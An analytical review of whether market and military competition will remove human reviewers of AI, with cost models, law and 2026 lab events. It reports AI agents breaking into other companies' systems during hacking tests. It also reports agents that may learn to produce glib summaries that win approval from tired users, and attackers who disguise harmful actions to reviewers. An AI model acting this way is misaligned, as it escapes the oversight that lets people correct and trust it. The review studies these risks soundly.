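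Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an AI learns more when it chooses its own data and experiments, and that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always limit itself to giving advice. These arguments are weaker reasons to remove the human reviewer than they seem. An AI can choose its own experiments in a simulation while a person still approves whatever it does outside. The comparison with tools also covers only what agents can do and leaves out the harm their mistakes could cause.

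Gwern's trading example supports the argument, at least for individual orders, but the chess example is weaker. Gwern says that human mistakes increasingly decided chess games from around 2007, but people with engines still outscored engines alone in 2014 and were about level with them in 2017.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, adds that it may not matter who removes the person. In his story of a "production web", companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers find they can let it run their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too fast for human-run banks, so they switch to digital currencies. In Critch's variations, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves and keep the business, but the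 story ends the same way.

Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Persuading one company to keep its managers would achieve little, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself. In one version of the story, regulation comes under pressure too, because countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose influence to countries with lax ones.

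A fully automated company still has owners, and it could in principle serve them as efficiently as it could do anything else. Removing people from planning doesn't by itself mean that they lose control of the result. Critch's bad ending also requires the companies' software to pursue goals that differ from what people want. He acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised standards and is likely to work differently in different industries.

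*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) treats the process as evolution. Natural selection needs three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies use different ones, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Human oversight could therefore disappear because firms with less of it grow faster and others imitate them, even if no one weighs its benefits and drawbacks.

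These conditions are too easy to meet to be informative about oversight in particular. Web browsers, Hendrycks's example, also meet them. Internet Explorer lost its users partly because of its reputation for being unstable and insecure, so selection favoured the safer product in that case. But customers could see the broken pages. Hendrycks points out that a product can also spread by only appearing useful, and this is more likely when customers can't see the errors.

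He also describes how an individual reviewer might lose the job. People check the AI's output carefully at first, months or years pass without any need for correction, and the company drops the checks to be more efficient. This is realistic, but a lack of corrections can mean either that the AI is rarely wrong or that the reviewer misses its errors. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and a tired reviewer catches 5% of its errors, the reviewer corrects one item in 2,000. The company could correctly conclude that this reviewer contributes very little, but not that the AI is right 99.95% of the time.

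In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage. They argue that this disadvantage could grow because governments tax and regulate human work much more heavily than AI, and because people stop investing in learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which leaves fewer people who could review the AI's work.

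Kulveit and colleagues argue that the laws and consumer choices that would normally protect people depend on people's economic importance. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend on companies they approve of, and companies would have more to spend on influencing politics and public opinion. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

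Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes feedback that strengthens the trend but none that weakens it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail, so workers, voters and professions might organise against automation long before it is complete. Jedlička is right that such conflict gets too little attention, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it. Neither paper estimates how strong each side would be, which would determine the outcome.

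### Drexler's reply: machine tactics, human strategy

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls the arguments for giving AI control of strategy "surprisingly weak". He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part. Planning can be one of these services. A fast-moving situation may need a machine's response, but for larger decisions AI advisers can prepare several excellent options, and people can take their time choosing between them. He adds that people can guide and monitor the work without taking part in it or holding it up.

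Trading firms already work roughly like this. In Anthropic's data on coding sessions, people likewise made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality "quite well", even though language models had developed very differently from what he expected.

His reply is strongest when a decision takes little time compared with the work that follows. Three days spent deciding on a year-long project add less than 1% to its length. But if AI shortens the project to a week, the same three days add 43%. As AI speeds up the work, having humans set strategy could also cause significant delays, though later than having them approve single steps.

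People also have to understand the options well enough for their choice to matter. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly went along with their agent. Drexler thinks AI advice can be objective, but concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

A company might also leave people out when they could still help. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models AI systems that choose business models for competing firms, and considers what happens if these systems stop coming up with new strategies. A person could then add a lot, but owners making good profits from the existing strategy may see no reason to change it. In that case, competition would not bring the person back, because every firm would be in the same position.

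### When a firm stops paying for review

Whether a company keeps a reviewer depends on amounts that it can estimate, at least roughly. As before, a is the AI's accuracy and c the reviewer's catch rate. Let L be the loss from an error that nobody catches. If R is the cost of the review and the delay it causes, a company that wants to maximise profit keeps the reviewer as long as

(1 − a) × c × L > R

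The left side is the average loss that the reviewer prevents per item. If the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors, each uncaught error loses $1,000 and each review costs $15, then the review is worth its cost until the AI is right 97% of the time. At 95% accuracy, the reviewer prevents an average loss of $25 per item. At 98%, that falls to $10, so the company saves $5 per item by dropping the review.

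| Change to the example | Accuracy at which the firm drops the reviewer |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Waiting for the review costs another $35 | 90% |
| The reviewer catches only 25% of errors | 94% |
| The firm bears only a fifth of each loss | 85% |
| An uncaught error costs $100,000 | 99.97% |

The rule doesn't count correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the reviewer does this to 1% of correct answers, and each such error costs $1,000, the switch comes at about 95% instead of 97%.

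The most worrying case is when people outside the firm bear most of the loss from an error. When a lender wrongly turns someone down, for example, most of the harm may fall on the applicant. A firm that bears a fifth of each loss drops the reviewer once the AI reaches 85% accuracy, but review would benefit society as a whole until the AI reaches 97%. At 90%, removing the reviewer saves the firm $5 per item and loses everyone else $40. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that kept the reviewer would have higher costs than rivals that didn't.

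Liability can correct the problem. If courts make the firm pay for the whole loss, the switch moves back to 97%. This works only if the people harmed notice the error and can prove it. If one in five receives compensation, the firm again bears a fifth of the loss.

A firm can also keep the reviewer for some of the work. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, so reviewing everything costs more than it saves. If half of the AI's errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the items, the error rate in that tenth is 10%, and a $15 review there prevents an average of $50 in losses. The firm would keep reviewing those items and stop reviewing the other 90%. Competition would then shrink the human share of the work well before it removed the person. The Swedish breast-screening trial saved readings in a similar way, although a radiologist still read every examination.

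### Approval without attention

A company can also keep the human reviewer but shorten the review so much that the person has little influence on the result. At $75 an hour, a 12-minute review costs $15. If a rule requires human approval but doesn't say how careful it must be, the company can comply with a ten-second approval that costs 21 cents.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of today's agents does this even if nobody intends it. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which the paper calls approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, users would have to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan and everything it has done so far, but current interfaces give them little help. The paper adds that overseeing agents weakens users' own skills, an effect Bainbridge warned about.

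According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of agents that ask permission for each action. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing the reviewer down with requests or by summarizing a harmful action so that it looks harmless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded long before anything visibly goes wrong, and that overload is more likely when several agents work together.

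Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. Tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries faster than ones that raise difficulties. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents will learn to produce more such summaries, which make users even less attentive. Parts of this loop have some support, since users prefer and trust models that too readily agree with them, but the loop as a whole is a hypothesis.

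The evidence that agents weaken people's judgment is also early. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite different from supervising an agent. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a document to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

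Their proposals include letting agents do low-risk steps without asking, grouping related actions into one review, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having people regularly do the work without AI. They also recommend choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve, so a worker whose bonus depends on the number of finished tasks would be a poor choice.

Companies can also plant known errors to find out how many a reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 4 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 20%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. But employers may use the results for other purposes, and reviewers may learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

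Better oversight can pay for itself even under competition. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, each uncaught error costs $1,000, and a $15 review catches 20% of errors. The review prevents only $10 of losses on average, so the company should drop it. If rotation and practice raise the catch rate to 50% and the cost to $20, the review prevents $25 of losses and is worth keeping. A company that looks only at its current reviewers would conclude that human review isn't worth its cost.

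### Laws, customers and rare disasters

A legal duty can make the fourth premise of the argument from competition false, because a rival gains nothing by removing a person whom everyone in the market has to keep. The broadest example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It requires developers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, notice anomalies, guard against automation bias, and override or stop the system.

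Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, a company may be able to comply with a supervisor who watches many decisions and rarely intervenes. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

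The duty also doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The delay fits Critch's story of countries loosening their rules to keep up, but it is weak evidence for that story because the European Commission also justified it on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Since 2018, however, EU data-protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, with some exceptions.

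California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is narrower. It keeps a person in the decision, but the word "alone" doesn't specify how much that person has to do. A manager could spend an hour on each case or confirm a list of names in a minute, and would be involved either way. The ban will protect workers better if employers have to show what the manager examined.

Customers can keep people employed even when no law requires it. If customers pay an extra $15 for a person's involvement, a human review that costs $15 is worth keeping even when the AI makes no errors. Chess is an extreme case, because engines play far better than people do, but the public still follows human tournaments because they want to watch people compete.

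This helps the people whom customers can see. A patient may insist on talking to a doctor, but few people know whether anyone checked the software that calculates their insurance premium, and they could not tell how careful the check was. Customers' preferences also matter less when companies sell mainly to other companies, as in Critch's production web. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right about incomes, many customers may no longer be able to afford the human version.

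Rare disasters could be a better reason to keep people involved, and Gwern accepts that fear of them may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Suppose most uncaught errors cost $1,000, but one in 10,000 costs $50 million. An uncaught error then costs about $6,000 on average. If reviewers catch half of the errors, a $15 review is worth paying for until the AI is right 99.5% of the time.

But a company may never see the reason for this caution. After 1,000 uncaught errors, there is a 90% chance that none of them was a disaster. A company that has had no disasters and estimates its losses from experience will put them at $1,000 per error and drop the reviewer at 97%. Limited liability has a similar effect. A company with only $10 million to lose faces an average loss of about $2,000 per error, so it drops the reviewer at 98.5%, and others bear the rest of the risk. Insurers and regulators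 see many companies, so they are better placed to notice rare losses and insist on precautions.

The calculation also assumes that a person would catch half of the disastrous errors, as they do with ordinary ones. At Knight Capital, an automatic limit would have helped far more than a person approving customers' orders. Fear of disasters is therefore a reason to pay for safeguards, but a person is only sometimes the best safeguard.

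### Military competition

War is often given as the main example of competition that no law can restrain, since a country can't sue an enemy for removing its human operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes a barely controlled AI race between the United States and China, and another among a handful of companies. Gwern argues that operational pressure was already turning the people who oversee American drones into rubber stamps, and that the Pentagon was sliding towards full autonomy despite promising to keep a person in charge.

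US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. For example, a commander could authorize a weapon to search a certain area for an hour and attack any enemy radar it finds. The commander would have judged the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody would approve the individual attacks.

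The 2023 text requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or very large attacks, because waiting for human approval could leave too little time to respond. A missile that travels one kilometre a second and is detected 20 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 20 seconds. If a person takes 15 seconds to approve a response, only five remain to shoot the missile down.

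*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automatic modes for engaging targets. So a military that stopped requiring human approval of every strike would be removing a person from one level of the decision, and could still comply with a policy like the directive. To find out whether people are losing control, we would need to know how many attacks follow from one human decision and how much the person knew when making it.

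The harms on both sides of the decision rule can be very large in war. A delay can lead to the loss of a ship, while a mistaken attack can kill civilians or start a larger conflict. Automation suits missile defence because there is little time to respond and the target is easy to identify. Someone planning an attack on a building in a city may have hours to check who is inside, so waiting for approval does little harm compared with the harm it could prevent. This fits Drexler's division between tactics and strategy.

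Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) makes a related argument from economics. When a technology lowers the price of one input, the inputs used with it become more valuable. AI does this for prediction, such as estimating where an enemy unit will be tomorrow, so judgment about how to use the prediction should become more important. This is persuasive as long as AI can predict but can't judge. The argument from competition assumes AI will eventually do both, so the disagreement is about how good AI will become.

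An opponent can also shorten the time available for a decision. If one side plans its attacks in minutes, a rival who takes an hour over each decision may be responding to a situation that no longer exists. Each side then has a reason to automate slightly more than the other, even if both would be safer at a slower pace. In a discussion of *Drexler on AI Risk*, one participant considers military AI especially risky because military goals are hard to specify and the incentive to get ahead is strong. Drexler's answer is that a well-prepared defender could have enough of an advantage in resources and planning that it would not need to rush. That may be true of a dominant power, but neither of two evenly matched powers would have such an advantage.

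### What the AI laboratories did in 2026

Companies that build advanced AI compete fiercely, and their conduct in 2026 is some evidence of whether competition overrides caution. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This roughly fits the argument from competition, because Anthropic tied its caution to its rivals' position.

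In the summer, the laboratories did pause some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models.

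The pauses suggest that serious incidents can constrain AI companies, although Ferguson had good reason to write in June that only money and physical limits constrained the two AI races. The decision rule would predict this effect. A break-in at another company makes the possible loss much more visible. It also makes lawsuits and regulation more likely, so the company bears more of the loss itself, and delay looks like a small loss by comparison.

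The pauses are weaker evidence that a company can be cautious on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the same summer, and the pauses that had ended by early September were short. A better test would be a company that stopped for many months while its competitors continued. Dropping the pledge does not show that caution is impossible either, since Anthropic still paused some of its training six months later.

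The dropped pledge and the pauses concern how fast a company develops AI and under what conditions, so they don't directly measure whether companies are removing human planners. A company could pause for a month and then give its agents more of the planning, or develop AI quickly while people make every important decision. To test the argument from competition directly, researchers would have to follow competing companies for several years, record who makes the planning decisions in each, and see whether the companies that hand more of those decisions to AI gain on the rest.
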